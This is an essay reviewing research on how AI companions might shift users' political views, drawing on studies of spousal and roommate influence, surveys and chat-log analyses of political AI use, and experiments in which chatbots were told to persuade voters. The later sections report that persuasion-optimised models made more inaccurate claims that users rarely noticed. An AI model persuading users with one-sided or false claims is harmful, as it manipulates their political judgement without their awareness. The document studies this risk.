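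The test for influence uses only the deviations. It measures whether a wife tends to rate National higher than she usually does the year after her husband rates it higher than he usually does. The partner effect is what remains after the model accounts for the fact that her own deviation tends to carry over from one year to the next, and that both partners may deviate together in the same year, for example after a scandal. A coefficient of 0.1 means that when one partner's support rises 1 point above its usual level, the other's is 0.1 points higher a year later than it would otherwise have been.

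| Outcome | Woman's effect on man | Man's effect on woman |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| National | 0.079 | 0.127 |
| Greens | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| Te Pāti Māori | 0.086 | 0.106 |
| New Zealand First | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| ACT | 0.182 | 0.270 |
| Liberal to conservative self-rating | −0.002 | 0.022 |

All twelve party coefficients were statistically significant. Women and men influenced each other about equally, except on ACT, where men had the larger effect.

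If a husband who usually gives National a 4 gives it a 6 one year, a coefficient of 0.127 implies that his wife's support a year later would be about 0.25 points higher than otherwise (2 × 0.127). On a scale of 0 to 100, his support would have risen by 33 points and hers by about 4. If nothing else changed, the model's carry-over coefficients for National (0.311 for women and 0.223 for men) imply that her extra support would fall to about 0.14 points on the original scale after two years and 0.06 after three, as both spouses drifted back to their usual levels.

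Fluit and colleagues suggest that small yearly changes could add up to meaningful shifts. By these coefficients, a single swing by the husband would not be enough, because its effect fades. He would have to keep moving or stay at his new position. If he stayed at 6, his wife's support would eventually settle about 0.37 points higher, or 6 points on the 0 to 100 scale. This is a rough estimate, because the model assumes that people return to their usual level and here the husband does not.

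The effects are medium to large by the usual guidelines for this kind of model, which are relative to other effects that researchers find after removing everything stable about a person. Those effects are mostly small, so 4 points out of 100 is still a small change when the question is whether a wife's vote would change.

#### Why general ideology did not move

Partners had no detectable effect on how liberal or conservative the other felt, although they were similar in this too (their stable levels correlated at 0.68). The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one men had on women's views of National. Fluit and colleagues suggest that couples probably talk about parties and policies more than about abstract labels, so each knows better what the other thinks of Labour than how liberal the other feels. They also suggest that people's self-ratings may hardly change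 from year to year, which leaves little for a partner to respond to.

Other work suggests that party loyalty is easier to influence than ideology. Hobbs (2015), in *Partisan Attachment or Life Stability*, followed the registrations of more than 20 million California voters over eight years and found that people switched party after separating from a spouse or roommate. He argues that many people keep their party because their lives and relationships stay the same, rather than because they are deeply attached to it. A separation often brings a new home and a lower income as well, so losing the partner's influence may not be the only reason people switch. The difference between party loyalty and ideology suggests that an AI companion may change a user's specific judgments, such as who is to blame for high rents, before she stops calling herself a conservative.

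In a smaller study from the same New Zealand panel, Matt Hammond and Chris Sibley followed 171 couples over four years, as the NZ Herald reported, and compared how partners' wellbeing and attitudes changed. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *New paper by Matt Hammond investigating personal relationships and wellbeing*, partners were similar on average but consistently changed independently of each other, with a few cases of short-term convergence in social and political views. This conflicts less with Fluit and colleagues' results than it seems to. Hammond and Sibley asked about matters such as how liberal people were, on which Fluit and colleagues also found no effect, and 171 couples are too few to reliably reveal an effect as small as 0.1.

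#### What the design cannot exclude

These husbands were not randomly assigned to like National more. The model allows for events that affect both partners in the same year, but an event can affect one partner first. If a man's hours are cut in March and the couple's savings run out the following spring, he may turn against the government a year before his wife does, even if he never mentions it to her. This would look like influence in the model. The large coefficients for ACT may have a similar explanation. Support for ACT also carried over most strongly from year to year, as it would if some couples were moving toward the party together over several years.

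The sample also limits the findings. The average participant completed fewer than three of the ten surveys. The couples had been together for 25 years on average, reported being highly satisfied, and had volunteered to take part as a pair. Fluit and colleagues think influence may be especially strong in such couples, because they have good reason to stay attuned to each other. But any influence the partners had on each other's views in their first years together is already part of their stable levels, where the model can't detect it.

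### Roommates and friends

When universities assign roommates, they remove much of the selection problem because the students don't choose each other. Logan Strother and colleagues surveyed first-year students at two large American universities before they arrived and again the following spring. *College roommates influence each other’s political ideology*, the team's own summary of the research in TheScienceBreaker, reports that students with a more conservative roommate tended to become a little more conservative, and students with a more liberal roommate a little more liberal.

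A student whose roommate is more conservative than she is will often be quite liberal herself, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whoever they live with. She may therefore seem to move toward her roommate's views even if the roommate has no influence on her. According to the news report *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time* (Ellwood, 2021), the effect also appears after the researchers accounted for each student's starting point, which largely answers this objection. The roommate assignment was not fully random because the universities considered some preferences, such as smoking and room type, but students could hardly have used these to pick a roommate for their politics.

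The effect was modest, as the paper's title indicates. The 1,641 students each chose one of five labels from "far left" to "far right", and only 24% chose a different one in the spring. Among those whose roommate had a different political alignment, more than three quarters kept the same label, according to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates’ political views*. This is about the same share as among all the students. Roommates therefore seem to have affected which way students moved more than how many moved. The data are from 2009 and 2010, when American politics was less hostile.

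Unlike the New Zealand couples, the roommates did influence each other's general ideology. One possible reason is that 18-year-old students are still deciding how to label their politics, whereas people in their fifties decided long ago. Another is that the roommates had only just met, so researchers could observe any influence as it began.

The evidence on friendship is less consistent. Sciences Po, a French university that specializes in politics and social science, assigns new students almost at random to integration groups that meet briefly before courses begin. Zenou and several co-authors (2025) used these groups to study friendships that formed because students were placed together by chance. Friendship reduced the difference between two students' opinions by 40% of a standard deviation of such differences. The method assumes that being in the same group affects opinions only through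 friendship, although group members also hear the same conversations.

Nearly all of this effect came from students who were already politically similar. They became friends, joined political associations together and grew more alike. Friendship had no significant influence between students with different politics. Roommates with different views did move toward each other, perhaps because friends can avoid a subject or see less of each other, while roommates have to keep sharing a room.

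### Getting someone to vote

Spouses, roommates and friends most clearly affect whether people vote, rather than what they think. A woman can go to the polls because her husband is going and still vote for the opposing candidate.

The political scientist David Nickerson tested whether people influence the turnout of those they live with, using a field experiment in households with two registered voters. Canvassers gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or a talk about recycling. Nickerson then checked whether the other person in the household had voted. The households differed systematically only in the topic of the talk, so neither people's tendency to live with similar people nor their shared circumstances could explain a difference in turnout. About 60% of the effect passed to the other person, a figure Hobbs, Christakis and Fowler also report in *Widowhood Effects in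 Voter Participation*. An appeal that raised turnout by 10 percentage points among those who heard it would therefore raise it by about 6 points among the people they lived with.

Hobbs and colleagues studied how a spouse's death affects whether the survivor votes. They linked nearly six million California voter records to death records and identified about 60,000 people who had probably lost a spouse around one of three elections in 2009 and 2010. They compared each with still-married voters of the same gender and party and similar age who had voted in the same past elections. Once the widowed voters' turnout had stabilized, it was nine percentage points lower than it would have been had their spouses lived.

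After a spouse's death, the survivor's turnout fell and then leveled off without recovering, and the decline may last indefinitely. This pattern fits the idea that many people vote because someone goes with them. If the cause were the survivor's own failing health, turnout should have kept falling, and if it were grief, turnout should have recovered as the grief eased. But widowhood can bring other lasting changes, such as losing the household's only driver, and these are hard to separate from the loss of a companion.

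Young people who have only just met can have a similar effect on each other. In *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, Gomez and Pietryka (2025) used public voting records to study randomly assigned college roommates. Roommates were about five percentage points more likely than chance to both vote or both stay home in the 2016 election. This influence was comparable to the link between students' turnout and their parents', and it was larger for women than for men.

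Voting is probably easier to pass on than an opinion. It happens on a known day, the other person can see whether you did it, and it takes an hour and no change of belief. Figures such as Nickerson's 60% therefore can't be used to estimate how much of an opinion passes from one person to another. For party support in New Zealand, the comparable figure is between 6% and 27% of one partner's change passing to the other after one year.

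### How far the comparison with an AI holds

An AI companion most resembles a spouse, roommate or close friend in how often people can talk to it. It is available every evening, unlike most roommates, and much of spouses' political talk seems to consist of passing remarks. People also confide in it. A tenant who tells a chatbot about her rent may also tell it about her marriage, and the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed trusted their chatbots' advice. An AI can imitate confiding in return, although it has no personal life to reveal. The studies of couples never varied attachment by itself, so experiments are needed to test whether people become easier to persuade once they feel attached to an AI.

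When a factory closes, a couple lose the same income and worry about the same children, so their views of unemployment benefits may change together even if neither persuades the other. An AI does not share the user's circumstances, so the raw similarity between spouses is a poor guide to its influence. The estimates from Jennings and Stoker and from Fluit and colleagues are a better guide because both teams tried to remove the effects of shared circumstances before measuring influence.

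People who live together also have a motive to agree, and no statistical model removes its effect. Fluit and colleagues expect partners to adopt each other's views partly because agreement brings a sense of belonging and disagreement is stressful in a relationship that both want to keep. The tenant has less need to keep the peace with a chatbot. She can tell it that it is wrong about landlords and ask it for a recipe a minute later. The figures for couples overstate what an AI could do if couples converge mainly to avoid quarrels, but they are more relevant if couples converge mainly because they hear each other's reasons and reactions day after day. The studies of couples cannot show which of these matters more.

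An AI also doesn't normally bring a social circle with it. The friends at Sciences Po joined political associations together, where they met like-minded people. A spouse brings in-laws and colleagues, and goes along to the polling station. A chatbot can remind the tenant of the election date, but the studies of turnout suggest that having company on the day is a large part of what gets people to vote.

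The most important difference is that spouses influence each other, whereas a user doesn't change what a chatbot tells other people. Suppose a wife stands at 40 and her husband at 60 on rent control, and each moves a tenth of the way toward the other. They end up at 42 and 58, so their average is still 50. If a tenant stands at 40 and her chatbot's answers reflect a position of 60, the same pull moves her to 42. The chatbot may adapt its answers to her, but its position for other users stays at 60. Influence that leaves a couple's average unchanged could therefore shift the average among users when one partner in every pair is the same AI.

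The New Zealand coefficients also describe what happens after a long-standing partner's views change. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be an update that changed how a familiar chatbot talked about landlords. First-year roommates are a closer comparison for someone who has just started to confide in an AI, because they began as strangers assigned to live together, shared no children or income, and were studied for only months. Most kept the political label they had arrived with. But a choice between five labels would miss a student who still called herself liberal in the spring and had changed her mind about rent control.

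## How often people talk politics with an AI they trust

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, so the effect of AI companions on public opinion depends on how many people confide in an AI and how often they talk politics with it. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people confide in one, but how often they talk politics is harder to find out because these conversations are private.

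### How many people confide in an AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of these, 49% used chatbots, and about half of those users did so daily. Only 10% of all adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center's figure for companion use, 27%, is much higher, mainly because it also counts people who use AI for amusement. Two thirds of its 1,000 companion users had used AI for entertainment in the past six months, while 38% had asked it for personal advice. Those who asked for advice make up about 10% of adult internet users, in line with Pew's figure for emotional support or advice.

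The share of companion users who see the AI as a friend depends on how the question is worded. When the center asked them directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes (about 8% of adult internet users). When it offered three descriptions of the relationship, only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" (about 5% of adult internet users), while 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations and 45% called it just a tool.

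Before their month-long trial in Britain, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 adult participants how they used AI. A third had used it for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the census, but these figures could be somewhat high because people who dislike AI may have been less willing to sign up for a month of talking to it. In both countries, many people have tried confiding in an AI, and perhaps one adult in 10 to 25 does so regularly or thinks of the AI as company.

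Trust was more common than friendship among the companion users the center surveyed. Of these users, 47% trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or quite a lot, and 39% told it things they wouldn't tell other people. A majority (59%) agreed that their conversations with chatbots reflected their real values and beliefs. A quarter had used AI to explore spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11% had used it to explore voting.

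Companion users with few friends relied on AI more. Of those with at most two close relationships, 44% considered AI a friend and 47% told it things they kept from people. Among those with six or more close relationships, the figures were 23% and 32%. A lonely user who gets a one-sided account of rent control from a chatbot has fewer people who might object to it. But lonely users were hardly more likely than the rest to have explored voting with AI (13% against 11%).

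### What 4.3 million conversations contain

Survey answers depend on what people remember and on what they regard as political. Zu avoided both problems by analyzing users' messages in three public collections of conversations from 2023 to 2025.

Zu counted a message as political if it concerned real public power or governing. This included elections, parties, courts, taxes, immigration and war, as well as practical matters such as a complaint to a government office or a question about how a benefit works. Zu excluded office politics, fiction and role-play. A conversation counted as political if it contained at least one political message.

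A small language model first filtered out messages with no plausible political content. Two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then independently labeled the rest, recording whether each message was political, its topic, what the user wanted and whether the user took a position. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, with Claude's as a check. Zu also compared the labels with human judgments of 3,000 messages. GPT-4.1-mini found 92% of the messages that people considered political, but people disagreed with 23% of those it marked as political. The counts are therefore more likely to be too high than too low by Zu's own definition.

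| Collection | Conversations | Political | Political, one user message | Political, 11 or more user messages | Political conversations in which the user takes a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 991,075 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | 129,337 | 18.7% | 16.3% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Across all three collections, 3.9% of conversations were political. Few of these were about elections. In WildChat, the largest collection, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations, or about one in 600 of all conversations. Legislation and government services each accounted for nearly four times as many. The political share ranged from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. Zu suggests that people may turn to AI where reliable information is scarce, or that AI users in poorer countries may be unusually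 interested in politics.

Politics came up more often in long conversations, but that doesn't necessarily mean it comes up more with a companion. Zu's explanation is that people get into politics while working through a problem over several messages, but longer conversations also have more chances to include a political message. If each message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of conversations with 11 messages would include at least one, twice the share Zu found. This comparison is rough because political messages tend to cluster, but it gives no reason to think that people become more political as they go on talking.

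Most political messages were practical. Of 248,935 such messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for a summary, translation or other processing of a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. Leaving out the most bureaucratic requests raised that share to 11.6%.

Zu concludes that AI is more an intermediary that helps people understand and deal with public life than a public square. That doesn't make it less influential. A tenant who tells a chatbot that landlords are greedy already has a view. If she instead asks why rents are rising, the chatbot has to select which causes to mention, and she may not yet have an opinion to set against its answer.

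### How the tone changed after the 2024 election

Zu also tested whether a major political event changes how people talk to AI. The Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6, 2024. WildChat records when and roughly where each conversation took place, so Zu could estimate the trends before and after the call and measure the jump between them.

Among US users, the share of conversations about politics rose by 3.9 percentage points. The share of political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, a large increase compared with the average of 8.2% across the whole collection. Emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Among users who took a position, hostility rose by 0.55 on a scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile), and positions became more extreme. Outside the United States, politics also came up slightly more often, but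 the tone did not clearly change.

Position-taking rose by the same 8.5 points in US conversations on political topics other than the election, such as immigration or welfare. The timing is less exact than the method suggests, because the tone had begun to shift as results came in, some hours before the official call. Zu did not follow individual users, so it is unclear whether the same people became more outspoken or different, more outspoken people took part. Total traffic did not jump, which makes a sudden influx of new users less likely.

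For companions, this means a two-year average may hide the days that matter most. Someone upset or elated by an election result may want to talk about it that night, when the companion would be replying to a person with strong feelings about politics. Zu did not examine the models' replies or whether anyone changed their mind.

### Whose conversations the logs record

These logs don't represent all users, and they are probably even less representative of people who confide in an AI. WildChat's users reached ChatGPT's models through a public service on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after agreeing that their conversations might be published. That gives people good reason to discuss their debts or marriages elsewhere. LMSYS-Chat comes from a site for comparing models, where users often put the same question to two unnamed models. It is hard to form a bond with a model you can't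 identify and may not use again.

ShareChat consists of conversations that users made public through share links. People tend to share what they think will interest others, which probably explains why so much of ShareChat is political and opinionated. Zu therefore treats differences between the collections as differences between settings, and does not use them to estimate how often AI users in general discuss politics.

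None of the three collections comes from a companion app, and Zu's definition would exclude much of what happens on one. If a Character.AI user argued with an invented president about a border wall, the coders might have dismissed it as role-play. How often politics comes up on such apps therefore can't be estimated from these logs. This gap matters less because most people who confide in an AI use a general chatbot. Among the Imagining the Digital Future Center's companion users, 54% used ChatGPT most, 27% Google's Gemini, and only 1% Character.AI. The more serious gap is that the collections lack private conversations between ChatGPT and ordinary users who have confided in it for months.

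It isn't clear whether people would talk about politics more or less with an AI they trust. Zu argues that people have less reason to air opinions in a private chat than on social media because they have no audience to perform for. But people also air opinions to their spouses when nobody else is listening. Someone who regards a chatbot as a confidante may talk to it more like a friend, and so state more opinions than a stranger testing two models would.

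### Why figures for election use range from 8% to 40%

Surveys can reach people whose conversations will never be public, but their results on election use differ widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the share of US adults who have used AI for election information at between 8% and 40%, "depending on how you ask". It attributes the 40% to a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and the 8% to Pew's 2026 report. But none of the questions printed in Pew's report are about elections, so the origin of the 8% is unclear. The closest question is about getting news from chatbots, which 13% of adults did.

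Other surveys fall between these extremes. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) found that 14% of US adults were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the 2024 presidential election. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that 15% of registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research planned to get political information from chatbots. The newsletter post *voters are using ai to fact check* reports that one in five adults in Britain said they had used a chatbot or AI search to find information about elections there.

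| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US companion users | Ever used AI to explore voting | 11% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Get news from chatbots | 13% |
| AP-NORC | US adults, 2023 | Likely to use AI for election information | 14% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | US registered voters | Plan to get political information from chatbots | 15% |
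| *voters are using ai to fact check* | UK adults | Used a chatbot or AI search for election information | About 20% |

The figures vary partly because some survey questions include AI search and others don't. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries above search results, more than use chatbots. People who look up a candidate may see such a summary without choosing to consult an AI. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* predicts that far more voters will come across AI election information this way than through chatbots.

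The survey questions also differ in whether they cover past use or plans, and many people never carry out their plans. "Election information" can mean a polling station's opening hours or advice on whom to vote for. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who wanted advice, but a survey question about information alone would count both kinds of request together.

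Some coverage confuses shares of all adults with shares of chatbot users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of adults, or 86% of chatbot users, use chatbots to search for information. A photo caption in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) gives the 42% as a share of users, about half the correct figure.

A larger limitation for the question of trusted companions is that the surveys all cover only times when people sought out political information. They would miss the conversation of the tenant who complained about her rent and heard about landlords, because she would truthfully answer that she had never used AI for an election.

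### Whether politics is too rare to matter

The logs suggest that politics plays little part in these conversations. At WildChat's rate, someone who talks to a chatbot once a day would have about one political conversation a month, take a political position about once a year, and discuss an election less than once a year. With so few political conversations, each would need to have a strong or long-lasting effect to shift the user's views much.

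Zu considers the share large enough to matter and compares it with Facebook, where political content made up about 6% of what US users saw in their feeds in 2020 and less than 3% in a later analysis. Comparing percentages overstates how much politics people encounter through AI. At a rate of 3%, a person who scrolls past 200 posts a day would see six political ones, more than she would discuss with a chatbot in several months of daily use. But she may look at each post for only a second or two, while the chatbot answers a question she asked.

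Political conversations can matter in a close relationship even when they are rare. Most of the long-married American couples in the previous section talked about politics seldom or occasionally, yet they seem to have influenced each other. But they had decades to do so, and few people have used a chatbot for more than three years.

A stronger objection, raised at the start, is that the logs miss politics that first comes up in the AI's reply. The check on the labels found that the coders caught 92% of political messages, but the checkers also read only what users wrote, so that figure doesn't cover politics the AI brought up first.

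Companion users bring up personal problems far more often than voting, and conversations about those problems could easily become political. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 67% had used AI to explore health or lifestyle, 41% finances, 31% family matters and 30% legal matters, compared with 11% for voting. A conversation about a medical bill can turn into one about who should pay for health care, and a conversation about being stopped by the police can turn into one about how police treat people.

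A conversation about a personal problem can also stay personal. Many conversations about health are about sleep or diet, and a chatbot can help with a budget without mentioning landlords. Zu's broad definition already covers many cases where personal and public matters meet, such as a question about housing benefit or a complaint to a police department. The logs and surveys don't show how common the remaining cases are, in which the user describes a private problem and the AI supplies the political explanation.

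Researchers could measure this with existing data, because the public collections include the models' replies. They could take messages about rent, medical bills or the police that Zu's coders marked as non-political, and count how often the reply names a cause or remedy that voters disagree about. If that happened in one reply in a hundred, the 3.9% would be a fair guide to how often politics comes up. If it happened in one in five, most political content in conversations about personal problems could come from the AI.

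## How far one conversation with an AI moves a political opinion

In experiments where an AI is told to persuade people, a conversation of about ten minutes moves their opinions on policy issues by roughly 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and their preferences between two famous candidates by 2 or 3 points. About a third of the change remains a month later. Most of this evidence comes from two studies published in December 2025, one on elections in *Nature* and one on policy issues in *Science*, and from further experiments in 2026.

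### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 participants rated their preference in the 2024 presidential race from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also named the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot, which could search the web and see the participant's answers, made a polite case over three rounds of messages.

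Every participant talked with a chatbot that took a side, so the study had no ordinary control group. Instead, the researchers compared the two groups whose chatbots took opposite sides. The difference between these groups combines the effects of both chatbots, so it is roughly twice the effect of one.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that the chatbots moved people 2 to 3 points toward the candidate they promoted. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. The commentary estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots' advantage is therefore modest, and advertising also reaches people who would never agree to a conversation.

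The effects were much larger in the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). The table shows how much more often people said they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in vote intention (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
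| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Lin and colleagues suggest, in replies to reviewers published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that new facts made little difference. A fourth experiment fits this explanation. Among 501 people in Massachusetts, chatbots moved support for legalizing psychedelic drugs, an issue few voters had spent years thinking about, by more than 10 points. People's views on whether new building lowers rents are weak and unstable, so that question is probably more like the psychedelics one than like Trump. The larger figures are therefore the better guide to the tenant's case.

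The researchers contacted the American participants again about 41 days later, and 84% answered. Roughly 34% of the original change remained, close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month.

### Policy issues, and the gain from conversation

The *Science* study covered 707 British policy issues, so its results don't depend on a few well-chosen topics. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average attitude shift of 9.4 points across all the conditions they tested, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position.

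A short text could have achieved most of what a ten-minute conversation did. Participants who only read a 200-word argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 6.1 points, and those who read one by the newer GPT-4.5 moved 6.9. Talking with the same models moved participants a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, or roughly half as much again.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had adjusted their behavior differently after the main training. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. According to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, this raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from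 about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. A company could therefore make its companion more persuasive through an update that users might not notice.

### Why facts did more than stories

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set, which told the chatbot only to be as persuasive as it could, shifted opinions by 8.3 points. Instructions to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. The others included storytelling and moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, and the best of these gained only 1.4 points over the basic set.

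Moral reframing and deep canvassing both did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them, is the method most like the way a companion talks. Human canvassers have used it successfully on doorsteps, so its weaker result here may be due more to how these models carried it out than to listening itself.

The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Conditions with more claims were more persuasive, by 0.3 points per additional claim, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The number of claims explains less of the overall effect of talking with an AI. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.3 points each account for less than 2 of the 9.4 points.

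A high density of claims could persuade people because each claim adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. Stories and emotional appeals may have added little because they take up space that claims could have filled.

Tailoring the argument to each participant added only 0.4 points on average. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that an argument that works on one person mostly works on others too.

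Lin and colleagues tested the same ideas by telling the chatbot not to use certain tactics. In Poland, telling it not to tailor its arguments made no detectable difference. In Canada and Poland, telling it not to use facts weakened its effect on candidate preference. The clearest change in vote intentions was for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. The chatbot arguing for him raised his support by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. But the no-facts instruction also banned rational argument and critical thinking, and one reviewer called it "extremely lobotomizing". Some of the drop in persuasion may have come from making the chatbot worse at conversation in general.

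Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that an instruction to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. They gave Hackenburg and colleagues' wording to newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive. But with GPT-5, a plain instruction to persuade raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 20 percentage points, while the instruction to use facts raised it by 11. An earlier model, GPT-4.1, was also less persuasive when told to use facts.

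When Chen and colleagues rated the conversations for ten strategies, they found no relationship between the use of sources and numbers and how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relationship. A chatbot may suggest actions mainly to people who already seem convinced, so this result doesn't show that the suggestions persuade people. The results do show that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so.

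### The trade-off with accuracy

The instructions and training methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations were accurate. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to focus on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most effective model, instructions, tailoring and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

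Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both December studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing claims may run out of accurate ones.

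All the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in all three countries, those supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the left-leaning or centrist one. The additional inaccuracies did not make them more persuasive.

Users can't be relied on to notice false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. If an AI gave a tenant eight reasons why rents are high and two were false, the tenant probably wouldn't know which two.

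### Newer models and expert humans

Chen and colleagues compared how much chatbots and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who support a policy. The video raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in 2025, found no clear difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and human campaign messages.

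The newer models also differed from one another. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 14.5%, Google's Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. If companions built on these models differ as much in ordinary conversation, the choice of app affects how far a user's views move.

In the comparison with experts, participants chatted about one of ten British policies for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Among the human persuaders, ordinary participants could earn a £10 bonus, while all the others competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

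| Persuaders | Attitude shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

For the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Their slight improvement could have been due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind.

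The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to a similar speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, which supports the idea that the AI wins by delivering more information. But people also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, which may explain part of the drop.

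The study also has the longest follow-up so far. Between 5 and 10 months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What this means for intimacy

These experiments show that an AI can move opinions considerably without the closeness people may feel to an AI companion. The participants had first encountered the chatbot minutes earlier, it had little or no information about them, and the methods that depend on personal connection were less persuasive than a list of facts.

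Intimacy may still matter. The tests of tailoring used a few facts about each person, far less than a chatbot could use if it remembered a year of someone's worries. None of the researchers gave participants time to form a bond. Lin and colleagues also found larger shifts among people who trusted AI more, although those with little trust shifted too. People who trust AI may differ in other ways, so this only weakly suggests that trust makes an AI's claims more convincing.

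Intimacy may matter mostly because it gives the AI more chances to supply information. A user who trusts a chatbot may ask it more questions, read its answers more carefully and check them less. If so, the tenant's views are more likely to move when the chatbot answers her question about why rents are rising than when it tells her that the increase sounds exhausting. In most of the political messages in Zu's logs, users asked for information or an explanation.

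### From opinions to political action

An AI that changes someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether talking with an AI could get people to sign real British petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After the conversation, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. In two experiments, talking with an AI that encouraged signing raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

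The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The experiments could have missed a moderate relationship, because one compared only 15 versions and the other only 8, and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced.

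The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures it produced came mainly from people who already had. A companion that agrees with the tenant about landlords may therefore get her to sign a petition for rent control without changing her opinion, and a study that measured only opinion would not detect that influence.

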